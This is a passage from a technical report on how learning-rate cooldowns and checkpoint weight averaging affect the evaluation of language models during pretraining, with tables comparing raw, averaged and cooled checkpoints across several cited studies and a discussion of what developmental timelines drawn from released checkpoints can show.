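| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

The two cooled models differed by more than 14 points on GSM8K, which the checkpoint and the schedule can't explain. Part of the cause was contamination that lowered Bison's score. Bison's training data included GSM8K test questions in a different format from Marin's standard test. Marin believes this made the model worse at the standard format, which contains special calculation marks. On HellaSwag, which tests ordinary text continuation, the two models scored almost the same.

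The loss can even rise in one cooldown and fall in another. During the first long cooldown of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, the loss on a standard set of web pages rose sharply. In the final cooldown, which used a different source of web text, it fell a lot. Marin attributes this to differences in how the sources format their text, but hasn't investigated further.

A cooldown that changes the data mix may reveal little about the checkpoint. For example, in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) took a model from NVIDIA and trained it further on English and Indian languages, first on 974 billion tokens in a broad phase, then on 195 billion higher-quality tokens in an annealing phase. The share of text in Indian languages fell from 44.8 per cent in the broad phase to 11.7 per cent in the annealing phase.

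| Test | Original model | After the broad phase | After annealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of nine English tests | 70.62 | 67.98 | 68.40 |
| MMLU | 78.50 | 75.20 | 75.11 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.83 | 54.78 | 55.43 |
| HumanEval | 31.71 | 29.88 | 34.15 |
| Average on Indian-language tests | 41.09 | 46.83 | 46.63 |

The results in English were mixed. Although 88 per cent of the annealing text was not in Indian languages, the English average recovered only about a sixth of what it had lost, and the MMLU score fell slightly further. Raj and colleagues point out that most of the new English text was reasoning, mathematics and code, with much less factual material. The rise on HumanEval would fit that explanation, but the model solved only seven more of the test's 164 problems.

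We can learn little about the cooldown gap from these scores, because Raj and colleagues did not anneal a copy on the unchanged mix. The gap may also have been small. Their peak learning rate was 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak for the 8-billion-parameter Japanese model, and the hill component should shrink in proportion. The settings for the broad phase also include a learning rate decay, so the checkpoint may have been partly cooled before annealing began.

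### A lower bound on what the run could show

A good score from a cooled branch proves that the checkpoint was close to a model that could achieve it, but a poor score is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a longer cooldown, a better-shaped schedule or different optimiser settings might have done better. A cooled score is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the best score a cooldown could reach from that checkpoint.

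The bound applies to the checkpoint plus the tokens in the branch. Those extra tokens make little difference in a 1 per cent cooldown, but the cooldown of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model increased its token count by a fifth. The bound holds only if leaked test questions haven't inflated the score and the difference is larger than chance would produce. Cooling sometimes lowers a benchmark score, so the raw reading may occasionally give the higher bound.

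Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on progress. Suppose a full cooldown would lower the loss by 0.10 at each of two checkpoints. If a fixed-length branch lowers it by 0.08 at the early checkpoint but only 0.05 at the late one, the difference between the cooled losses will understate the improvement between the checkpoints by 0.03. For comparisons over time, the cooldowns need to be equally complete as well as on the same data.

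To measure how much the main run has learned, a developer should keep the pretraining mix unchanged in the cooled branch. To find out what someone could make from the weights, the developer can reasonably use the best data available, as long as they attribute the result to the checkpoint and the data together. Bison's 54.7 on GSM8K was a valid lower bound on the score possible from those weights, but Mantis showed that it was at least 14 points too low.

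## Averaging checkpoints instead of cooling them

A developer who has saved several recent checkpoints can imitate a cooldown by averaging their weights, which researchers call checkpoint merging or weight averaging. This requires no more training, so it saves the compute that a cooled branch would use, and it leaves the main run unchanged. However, the averaged model only approximates a cooled one.

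### Why an average resembles a cooldown

Take four successive checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate. Call the first one θ, and call the changes in the weights from each checkpoint to the next u₁, u₂ and u₃. The four checkpoints are then θ, θ + u₁, θ + u₁ + u₂ and θ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and their mean is

θ + ¾ u₁ + ½ u₂ + ¼ u₃

Three of the four checkpoints contain u₁, but only the last contains u₃. The average therefore applies early changes almost in full and late ones weakly, much as a linearly falling learning rate would.

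*WSM*, by researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group, extends this to other shapes of cooldown. If c_j is the share of checkpoint j in the average, the change leading up to checkpoint i gets the multiplier

w_i = c_i + c_(i+1) + … + c_k

where k is the newest checkpoint. A developer can also choose the multipliers first and work backwards, using c_j = w_j − w_(j+1). Copying a 1 − √x cooldown with four checkpoints takes multipliers of 0.50, 0.29 and 0.13, which give the checkpoints shares of 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13 from oldest to newest. The oldest checkpoint gets half the total because this kind of cooldown cuts the learning rate so early.

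The comparison is flawed because the optimiser computed all these changes at uncooled weights. In a real cooldown, the weights would have begun to settle after the first learning rate cuts, so the later gradients would have been different. The derivation in *WSM* treats the changes as independent and ignores the optimiser's running averages.

In the river-valley picture, this matters little along the river, where the slope is about the same whether or not the weights are bouncing. Across the valley, independent bounces partly cancel, as in the blend of two GPT-2 checkpoints. An even average of N checkpoints should therefore keep only 1/N of the hill component. In one experiment, *WSM* averaged different numbers of checkpoints from the same 80 billion tokens of training, which allows a rough check of this prediction.

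| Checkpoints averaged | Spacing in tokens | Hill component removed, in theory | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 0% | 59.0 |
| 2 | 40 billion | 50% | 60.2 |
| 4 | 20 billion | 75% | 61.0 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 88% | 61.3 |
| 16 | 5 billion | 94% | 61.3 |

The scores follow the theory quite well, with about half the total gain coming from the second checkpoint. Each score is an average over general knowledge, professional knowledge, maths and code. The scores leave out a fifth category, language modelling, where the single checkpoint scored 15 points below all the averaged checkpoints. That gap is so out of line with the other categories that it may be an error.

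An average also reflects a slightly earlier point in training than its newest checkpoint. In the hypothetical run from the start of this report, an even average over the last 40 billion tokens lags by about 20 billion tokens. The loss in that run fell by 0.01 per 40 billion tokens, so the lag adds about 0.005 to the loss, far less than the 0.09 that cooling removed. The average of checkpoints from 360 billion to 400 billion tokens therefore corresponds to a cooldown that began at 360 billion and has just finished. A branch that starts cooling at 400 billion tokens would end up further along in training.

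### How close averages come to real cooldowns

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is an early focused study of merging. It compares simple, weighted and exponential averages, mostly at a constant learning rate, and according to *WSM* it concludes that an average can match an annealed model.

The Ant Group researchers tested this in one long run of a model that uses 1.4 billion of its 16.3 billion parameters for each token. They ran cooldowns of 100 billion tokens starting at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, and compared each with an equally weighted average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The averages scored close to the cooled models each time.

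In a smaller study, *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison. They averaged 15 checkpoints, spaced 4 billion tokens apart, from a 2-billion-parameter model. They also cooled the model over the stretch leading up to each of the same token counts. The scores are average accuracy on common-sense, science and multilingual tests.

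| Tokens | Raw checkpoint | Average of 15 checkpoints | Cooled model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 629 billion | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 1,342 billion | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| 2,306 billion | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 |

Averaging recovered the whole gap to the cooled model at the first point, about 90 per cent at the second and 70 per cent at the third. The decline may reflect differences between the cooldowns rather than averaging getting worse as training goes on. The later two cooldowns were longer and ended at a hundredth of the peak learning rate, whereas the first stopped at a tenth. The developers also moved towards better data during cooldown, so part of the cooled model's lead may come from the data.

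Averaging works less well as a complete replacement for lowering the learning rate. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested this on seven standard training tasks, including translation, speech recognition, image classification and the reconstruction of medical scans. Each task had well-tuned settings, which makes the test demanding, but none of the tasks is language model pretraining.

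With a normal falling schedule, the averaged model reached a target score in 78 per cent of the usual number of steps. The best window (the stretch of training the averaged checkpoints cover) was around 1 per cent of the run. Throughout training, the averaged model performed about as well as a separate run with a shorter schedule, so it showed early on roughly how a finished model would perform.

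Ajroldi and colleagues varied how far the learning rate fell while training a speech recognition model. Averaging helped a lot when the rate stayed at its peak or fell only to half of it. When the rate fell to zero, the averaged and raw models ended up almost the same. Across the seven tasks, a constant rate with averaging did worse than a falling rate on every task except the medical scans, where results varied widely between runs. Averaging with a falling rate worked best, but it was only slightly better than a falling rate alone.

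### Can an average beat a cooldown?

*WSM* claims that averaging checkpoints works better than a cooldown, not just as well. From a checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens, the researchers trained two copies on 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. One copy followed a 1 − √x cooldown. The other stayed at the peak learning rate, and the researchers then averaged its recent checkpoints. The best averaged model scored 63.95 and the best cooled one 62.67. This lead of about 1.3 points fell to 1.2 after both had the same fine-tuning. The larger gains in the paper's summary are relative. For example, the 5.5 per cent gain on MMLU-Pro is a gain of 2.1 points.

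Much of this lead may come from the averaged model learning more from the new, better data. A 1 − √x cooldown over 400 billion tokens lowers the learning rate from the start, so it moves the weights only as far as about 133 billion tokens at the peak rate would. An even average of the last four checkpoints, saved every 25 billion tokens, is equivalent to about 360 billion tokens at that rate. This explanation fits the paper's other results, in which averaging had a smaller advantage during ordinary pretraining, when the data didn't change. The researchers also tried several window lengths and reported the best-scoring model, which gives averaging more chances to score well by luck.

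The averaged model's loss was 0.697, higher than the cooled model's 0.675. The researchers interpret the higher loss as a sign of better generalisation, but as an estimate of the cooled model's loss, it is 0.022 too high.

NVIDIA tested averaging at a much larger scale when it trained *Nemotron 3 Super* on 25 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate over the last 5 trillion. It saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and computed averages over the last 125 billion, 250 billion and 500 billion tokens, with each checkpoint's share chosen to imitate a 1 − √x cooldown. NVIDIA estimates that using these averages to measure progress avoided cooldown runs that would have used up to 16 per cent of the pretraining compute.

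During the constant phase, the best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the raw checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the raw scores understated progress in a very large run. It is less reliable as an estimate of the cooldown gap, because NVIDIA did not run the cooled branches that would have confirmed it, and choosing the best of three scores biases the estimate slightly upward. The difference narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, and by the end the raw and averaged scores mostly matched.

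NVIDIA also checked the claim that averages can beat cooldowns, using a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. It reproduced the advantage for windows of about 500 billion tokens, close to the length in *WSM*, but at 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens the averages did no better than the cooled checkpoints. The two sets of results are compatible if the advantage is limited to short cooldowns.

The reason for that limit is not settled. In the river-valley picture, one possibility is that the river bends. The average of points along a long, curved stretch would then lie off the valley floor, whereas a real cooldown can follow the bend. NVIDIA tried only one set of shares and one spacing, and says other choices might recover the gain over long windows. It still used averaging alongside the full cooldown, and the base model it chose for later training was an average of checkpoints spanning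 500 billion tokens.

### Bias and noise

Raw mid-training scores are too low on average (bias) and vary between checkpoints (noise). Suppose a model would score 52 after a cooldown, while its raw checkpoints score 50 on average and vary by a point either way. Averaging ten raw scores reduces the noise, but the mean will still be about 2 points too low. Averaging the weights of the ten checkpoints and testing the resulting model once can reduce both the bias and the noise.

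*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores kept rising and falling in eight of nine task categories, with translation the exception. Answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong late into training. Larger models were not consistently steadier. The paper doesn't give the learning rate schedule, so these swings can't be attributed to a high rate.

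Over the last fifth of training, averaging the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints raised its mean overall score from 0.477 to 0.483 and cut the standard deviation from 0.006 to 0.004. Nishida and colleagues' theoretical argument explains only the drop in standard deviation. It assumes that scores vary linearly with the weights, in which case the averaged model would score exactly the checkpoints' mean score. The small rise in the mean suggests that the score also curves, as it would near the bottom of a valley in the loss.

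*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much noise obscures progress, using Kendall's rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in the run and its score. The correlation is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher and near 0 if the order looks random. They compared raw scores with those of averaged models on 14 benchmarks, using checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart.

| | Raw | 4 averaged | 8 averaged | 12 averaged |
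| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE (reading) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| MATH | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Mean of all 14 benchmarks | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

On MATH, the order of the raw scores was close to random, but the scores of eight-checkpoint averages clearly improved. These correlations measure only how steadily scores rise, and scores can rise steadily while all being too low. Neighbouring averages also share most of their checkpoints, so a smooth curve contains fewer independent measurements than it appears to.

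Some noise comes from the test itself, because a model writing out an answer can succeed or fail by luck on a single attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. For their largest model, the mean correlation on four maths and programming tests was 0.65 for raw checkpoints with one attempt. It rose to 0.73 with checkpoint averaging alone, 0.72 with 16 attempts alone and 0.81 with both.

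The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of checkpoint. In another experiment, the team pretrained 12 small models that differed only in their learning rate schedule over the last tenth of training, then fine-tuned them all the same way. Ranking the models before fine-tuning by a single answer per question put half of the 66 pairs in the wrong order, no better than chance. Allowing 16 attempts per question reduced this to 15 pairs. However, 16 attempts measure something slightly different from one, and they are unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing eventually finds the right option.

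Averaging the weights of one run also leaves some errors in place. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, split the excess loss of an averaged model into three parts:

excess loss = bias + (fluctuation within the run) / K_eff + variation between runs

K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints. Bias here means how far the typical averaged model is from the minimum, which is narrower than the earlier use of the word for low scores. The last term covers differences that persist to the end of a run, such as those caused by its data order. Averaging more checkpoints from the same run can't reduce this term.

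Huang and colleagues trained several branches of a 7.9-billion-parameter model from one checkpoint, using different data orders and settings. The best average of checkpoints from a single branch scored 68.55. Averaging checkpoints across branches raised the score to 68.72 with the same total number of training tokens, and to 68.96 when each branch was trained in full. These differences are small, but they suggest that a half-point gap between two merged models may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

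### When averaging misreads a run

Checkpoints saved too close together bounce in similar ways, so averaging them removes little. If ρ is the average correlation between their bounces,

remaining share of the noise = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Averaging eight checkpoints leaves an eighth of the noise variance if their noise is independent, but more than half if the correlation between each pair is 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that the correlation is negligible when checkpoints are a few billion tokens apart. In the *WSM* experiment, averaging 16 checkpoints spaced 5 billion tokens apart worked about as well as averaging eight spaced 10 billion apart, which is consistent with their argument, but the experiment did not test smaller gaps.

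For outsiders, who can use only the checkpoints a developer has released, the spacing is more often too wide. Curci and colleagues found public checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, only every 94.4 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, averaging five of them raised its score by 1.3 points, but averaging 15, which covers about 1.4 trillion tokens, raised it by only 0.1. Wide windows are especially risky early in training, when the model is changing fast. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 125 billion tokens into training, averaging 15 checkpoints slightly lowered the score, while averaging five raised it by 0.5.

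Averaging helps less while the learning rate is falling, because the checkpoints move closer together as the steps shrink, leaving less bouncing to cancel. In Curci and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, averaging added 1.6 to 1.8 points at a constant rate but only 0.1 to 0.5 near the end of a cooldown. The gain should be small there, since the raw checkpoint is already nearly finished. Averaging can also lower the score if the window reaches back too far and mixes nearly finished checkpoints with older ones saved at a higher learning rate. Near the end of SmolLM3's cooldown, averaging the 13 checkpoints available from that phase lowered the score by 1.4 points.

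Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, explain this as a contest between lag and noise. Averaging pulls the model back towards older weights, and helps only if the noise it removes is worth more than the progress it loses. Their solution is to go part of the way:

returned model = (1 − α) · (last checkpoint) + α · (average of recent checkpoints)

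One test of checkpoint averaging used a 286-million-parameter model trained on about 98 million tokens, far less than a real pretraining run. Once the learning rate had fallen to 5 per cent of its peak, a full average of eight checkpoints did slightly worse than the last checkpoint alone. Moving the last checkpoint 40 per cent of the way towards that average did slightly better. The differences were under 0.001 bits per byte (loss measured per byte of text) but consistent over five runs.

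The same experiments show that averaging can reverse a comparison between schedules. Lowering the learning rate to 15 per cent of its peak instead of 5 per cent worsened the last checkpoint by 0.0038 bits per byte but improved the partly averaged model by 0.0008. Someone who planned to release an average but compared only the raw checkpoints would have wrongly chosen the lower final rate. Ousherovitch and Wang repeated the test with a different optimiser, and the higher rate again looked better for averaged models than for raw ones.

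This will matter more if developers stop lowering the learning rate at the end of training. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez et al., 2026) combines weight averaging with learning rate schedules that don't need a fixed end date. If a run relies on averaging to produce its finished model, it may have no final cooldown in which the raw weights catch up, so even the last raw checkpoint could understate the finished model's performance.

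## Studies of how models develop, read from released checkpoints

Researchers who want to know when a language model acquires a skill usually download a series of checkpoints from someone else's training run, test each one and plot the results against training steps. They use the same method to find when a model develops circuits (groups of weights that together carry out one operation) and behaviours such as inventing facts. Every such timeline also reflects the learning rate schedule of the original run.

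### The public suites and their schedules

Studies commonly use Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Studies often combine several model families. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

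| Suite | Public models | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 154 checkpoints per model, over about 300 billion tokens | Cosine, falling to a tenth of the peak |
| OLMo 2 7B | Checkpoints up to step 928,646, plus the finished model | Cosine, stopped early, then a cooldown on new data |
| Olmo 3 | Checkpoints from stages of 1,413,814, 47,600 and 11,921 steps | A separate schedule in each stage |
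| SmolLM3 | A checkpoint every 94.4 billion tokens | WSD |
| EvoLM | Over 100 finished models, pretrained on 10 billion to 320 billion tokens | A complete decay for each model |

In Pythia, the learning rate is at 98 per cent of its peak at step 13,000, 63 per cent at step 63,000 and 26 per cent at step 103,000. If the hill component is proportional to the learning rate, it shrinks throughout the run, with about 70 per cent of the reduction between steps 33,000 and 103,000. This would make the model seem to develop more in the middle of the run than it did. In a WSD suite, the hill component stays roughly constant for most of training and then disappears during a short cooldown.

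Warmup affects the earliest checkpoints. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) follows a small model whose learning rate rose over the first 32,000 steps. At step 16,000 the rate was half its peak, so bouncing hid less of the model's progress, but the weights had moved only about a quarter as far as they would have at the full rate.

### How a schedule distorts a timeline

Suppose a researcher dates a skill to the first checkpoint whose score passes some threshold. If raw scores are g points too low and rise by s points per billion tokens, the date will be late by about g/s billion tokens. Qi and colleagues measured a gap of a third of a point on cloze tests. Early in training, when the score rises by 3 points over 20 billion tokens, a gap of that size delays the date by only about 2 billion tokens. But their billion-parameter model gained less than a point between 80 billion and 160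 billion tokens, so the same gap there would delay the date by more than 25 billion tokens.

The delay was much longer in *ZEMA*, which trained a 9-million-parameter model on simple stories. A 65-million-token run with the standard Adam optimiser reached a perplexity of 6.26. A 3.2-billion-token run with the same batch size and peak learning rate took about 730 million tokens to reach that perplexity, 11 times as many. The short run had presumably completed its learning rate schedule, while the long one was still early in its cosine decay. The long run also spent its first 320 million tokens warming up, so the cooldown doesn't explain the whole difference.

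A falling learning rate can also produce a late jump that looks like a developmental event. In a plot of OLMo 2 7B, the finished model would come right after the checkpoint at step 928,646 and score noticeably higher, as if it had suddenly learned to answer multiple-choice questions. In the developers' control, cooling the model on unchanged data produced most of the multiple-choice gain, so that part of the jump would have appeared whenever they lowered the rate. Similar jumps came trillions of tokens apart in the three cooled copies of Liu and colleagues' Japanese model, which suggests that their timing depended on the schedule. The rise in MMLU that Li and colleagues saw at a constant rate, on unchanged data, is a better candidate for a real developmental event.

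Comparing models of different sizes at the same step can also mislead. For example, two models might each be trained on 300 billion tokens, the smaller with 0.5 million tokens per step and the larger with 2 million. At step 100,000, the smaller model is a sixth of the way through its run and the larger is two-thirds of the way through. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak, their learning rates are at 94 and 33 per cent of their peaks. The larger model has been trained on four times as much text and is much closer to the end of its run, so a difference between them may have little to do with size.

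This is a practical problem with Meta's OPT models, which differ in both batch size and number of steps. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) therefore plots results against compute and validation perplexity instead of steps. Pythia's models all use the same batch size and number of steps, which avoids most of the problem, but the larger ones have lower peak learning rates, so raw losses may still be biased by different amounts at different model sizes.

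*ZEMA* shows how a comparison at a fixed number of steps can produce a false trend. After 2,000 steps, Adam was ahead of the paper's new algorithm by 2.1 per cent in perplexity with small batches and by 3.6 per cent with batches four times as large, suggesting that the new algorithm coped badly with large batches. In the full runs, the new algorithm overtook Adam after about 0.4 billion tokens at both batch sizes (12,207 steps with small batches and 3,052 with large ones), and the two finished level.

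### The dispute over incomplete decay

Qi and colleagues criticise two influential papers for relying on intermediate checkpoints, saved before the learning rate had finished decaying, which makes fair comparisons harder. One is by Xia and colleagues. The other, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), argues that too much pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning.

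Xia and colleagues studied six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The objection does not apply to their results from final checkpoints. In one test, they replaced between 20 and 100 per cent of the word pieces in ordinary text with random ones, and larger models still predicted the altered text better. They also generated text designed to be more likely under the 125-million-parameter model than under the 30-billion-parameter one. This text was grammatical but often made little sense, and its perplexity rose with model size. The same pattern appeared in the final checkpoints of GPT-Neo, a separate family trained on other data.

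Their claims about the order of learning do depend on intermediate checkpoints. One concerns individual next-token predictions, which they sorted by fitting a trend to each prediction's perplexity over the rest of training. They counted a prediction as already learned if it had no clear trend and its first and last perplexities were within 5 per cent of its average. Within this band, loss can fall by at most ln(1.05/0.95), or 0.10. Cooling lowered the average loss by 0.05 to 0.11 in the controlled comparisons, so some predictions that appeared to be still improving may have improved only because the learning rate fell.

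Another claim is that perplexity predicts how well a model does on 74 multiple-choice tasks, given a few examples in the prompt, whatever the model's size. Plotting scores against perplexity instead of steps corrects for some of the schedule's effect, because an uncooled checkpoint is plotted at its own, higher perplexity. Some of the effect remains because cooling raises accuracy less than the fall in loss would predict, by about 2 points in Yano and colleagues' larger model. An error of that size could make neighbouring checkpoints harder to compare, but it is unlikely to create a relationship that holds across a 1,400-fold range of model sizes.

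Xia and colleagues also found that all the models at first got better at predicting the grammatical but nonsensical text, and that the larger ones later got worse at it. Lowering the learning rate is unlikely to explain the later worsening alone, because it normally reduces loss. But exactly when each of the larger models started to get worse could still depend on its learning rate schedule.

### Does longer pretraining make a model harder to fine-tune?

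Springer and colleagues fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360's 7-billion-parameter Amber. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the fine-tuning task. OLMo-1B's scores before fine-tuning improved throughout pretraining. But after instruction fine-tuning, its 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower than its 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. The later checkpoint also did worse on several reasoning and question-answering tests, scoring at about the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and place its start at about 2.5 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B. They did not see it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens.

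All of these checkpoints came from single runs, so later ones had lower learning rates as well as more training. If incomplete decay makes a checkpoint worse, as Qi and colleagues suggest, it hurts the earlier ones more, and the real effect of overtraining would be larger than the measured one. But Yano and colleagues found that models trained at a constant learning rate often did better after fine-tuning. If that holds here, the earlier checkpoints had an advantage, and some of the apparent damage from extra pretraining may have come from the falling learning rate.

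To control for this confounder, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had, the more the noise raised its perplexity. As the pretraining budget grew, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose, because the damage eventually grew faster than the model improved.

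They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models on maths, code and question answering at fixed learning rates. The damage stayed small at low rates, but at high rates longer pretraining eventually gave a worse model, sometimes even on the fine-tuning task. This is strong evidence that extra pretraining can make a small model more fragile even when every run finishes its learning-rate decay. The largest budget was over 4,000 tokens per parameter, for the 30-million-parameter model, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the control covers a similar degree of overtraining.

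The control can't confirm the 2.5-trillion-token threshold for OLMo-1B, because the experiment included no billion-parameter model trained or cooled at several budgets. Qi and colleagues came closer with their own fully decayed billion-parameter models. They trained these further on maths and general text, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers). The table compares two pretraining budgets. Majority accuracy counts a problem as solved if the most common of 16 answers is correct.

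| After reinforcement learning | 160 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, majority of 16 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Other reasoning, one answer | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| Other reasoning, majority of 16 | 31.6% | 29.9% |
| Other reasoning, any of 16 correct | 64.9% | 62.6% |

Doubling the pretraining improved maths but slightly lowered scores on two of the three measures of reasoning outside maths. Qi and colleagues consider this consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding. The damage is much less clear than in the small models, though these models had only 320 tokens per parameter. Qi and colleagues' objection is a good reason to distrust the exact point at which OLMo-1B is said to have become overtrained, but their results give some support to the general claim.

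### What a lower learning rate can make worse

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, varying the share of the run over which they lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. They then fine-tuned the models on code. A cooldown over 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest they tried, 5 per cent, gave the best trade-off between learning to code and retaining what the model had learned before.

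Their explanation starts from an approximation for how much a small change to the weights raises the original loss:

increase in loss ≈ ½ · (size of the change)² · (curvature in that direction)

Sharper curvature therefore means more damage, as Yano and colleagues also suggested. Training at a learning rate η tends to keep the sharpest curvature near or below 2/η. Above that limit, the weights overshoot further with every step. Lowering η raises the limit, so the weights can settle where the curvature is sharper. So a cooldown can improve the model as it stands while making it easier to damage.

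Watts and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for a further 50 billion tokens with a method designed to find flatter regions. Compared with the standard method, it reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on maths and by 40 per cent after compression to 4 bits per weight. So finishing a model doesn't have to make it this much more fragile.

Compression of this kind, called quantization, stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs fewer resources to run. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that higher learning rates led to less quantization error, including in a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant rate on 100 billion tokens. But the error also depends on the earlier part of the schedule, so the current learning rate is a poor guide by itself. In the same paper, a cosine run had both less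 quantization error and a lower validation loss than WSD runs, even though its learning rate fell rapidly from a much higher peak.

A small experiment in *Don't assume your final checkpoint is the best one to quantize*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, followed three versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. One was the original, one had a different data order and one had different starting weights. Between step 84,000 and the end, as the learning rate fell from about 43 to 10 per cent of its peak, the loss added by simple 4-bit rounding grew in all three:

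| Version | Added loss at step 84,000 | Added loss at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.43 | 2.93 |
| Different data order | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Different starting weights | 0.26 | 1.49 |

The falling learning rate may not be the cause, since each model also processed over 120 billion more tokens in that time. The effect was much weaker with a more practical 4-bit method, where none of the three increases was statistically clear. The uncompressed models had also become worse at predicting a sample of Wikipedia text, by 0.06 to 0.14, so the later checkpoints had problems besides compression. The original post reports no such effect in another model, TinyLlama. When choosing a checkpoint to compress, it is safer to test it with the intended method than to assume that the most finished model is best.

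### One checkpoint against six

Even after the learning rate has been lowered, a checkpoint can lead to a wrong conclusion if the test is noisy. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) studies models that spent their first 500 steps on artificial data, such as sequences of nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Earlier work had suggested that this helps because it prepares a model for grammar. The paper tests that explanation with BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

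In one 500-million-parameter model, the bracket training raised the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, step 10,000, but the average effect over six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000 was −0.28 points. The sign changed in the same way in 6 of 12 combinations of model size and training data, but it never changed for the average of ten other benchmarks.

The learning rate is unlikely to explain the reversal. It fell only over the last 1,000 steps, so the checkpoint at step 10,000 was the only cooled one of the six, and cooling might have revealed a real benefit that was hidden in the other five, which averaged −0.92. But in some of the other combinations, the cooled checkpoint gave the worse result. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the bracket-trained version was 0.7 points behind on BLiMP at 84 billion tokens and 15.5 points behind at the end,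 while its average on the other benchmarks was 1.6 points ahead. When the researchers repeated another 3-billion-parameter experiment with three random seeds, the average effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

Five of the six scores in each average came from uncooled checkpoints, so the averages may still be biased. On the ten other benchmarks, the benefit of bracket training averaged 1.6 points at the cooled checkpoint and 1.1 at the five before it. It was larger at the cooled checkpoint in 10 of the 12 combinations. Some of this difference may come from the extra training, but uncooled checkpoints may well have understated the benefit. When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated their analysis without the cooled checkpoint, the benefit was positive in 10 combinations instead of 11, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the cooldown.

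### Repeating a finding on cooled branches

The same paper allows a rough comparison between finished and unfinished 3-billion-parameter models at 21 billion tokens. The finished runs ended there, while the unfinished ones were partway through 100 billion tokens. On web text, bracket training added 1.9 points in the finished run and 1.2 in the unfinished one. On a more varied mix, it added 1.5 and 1.1. The gain was larger in the finished run both times, but differences this small could be noise, and the longer runs also had a longer warmup.

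Cooled branches could directly test a developmental finding. Suppose a study of Pythia reports that a skill appears between steps 30,000 and 40,000. A researcher could take the checkpoints at steps 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 and train two branches from each on the original data mix for another 3,000 steps. In one branch the learning rate would fall to zero, and in the other it would stay constant. The eight branches would take 24,000 steps in all, about 17 per cent of the original run.

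If the skill appears in the cooled branch from step 20,000 but not in its constant-rate partner, the original study dated it too late. If it appears in both, the extra training was enough to produce it. If the cooled branches show the same order and timing as the raw checkpoints, the schedule probably didn't cause the finding. The researcher should choose the threshold for counting the skill as present in advance and repeat the branches with different data orders, since one noisy test could otherwise move the date by thousands of steps.

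### What a careful paper discloses

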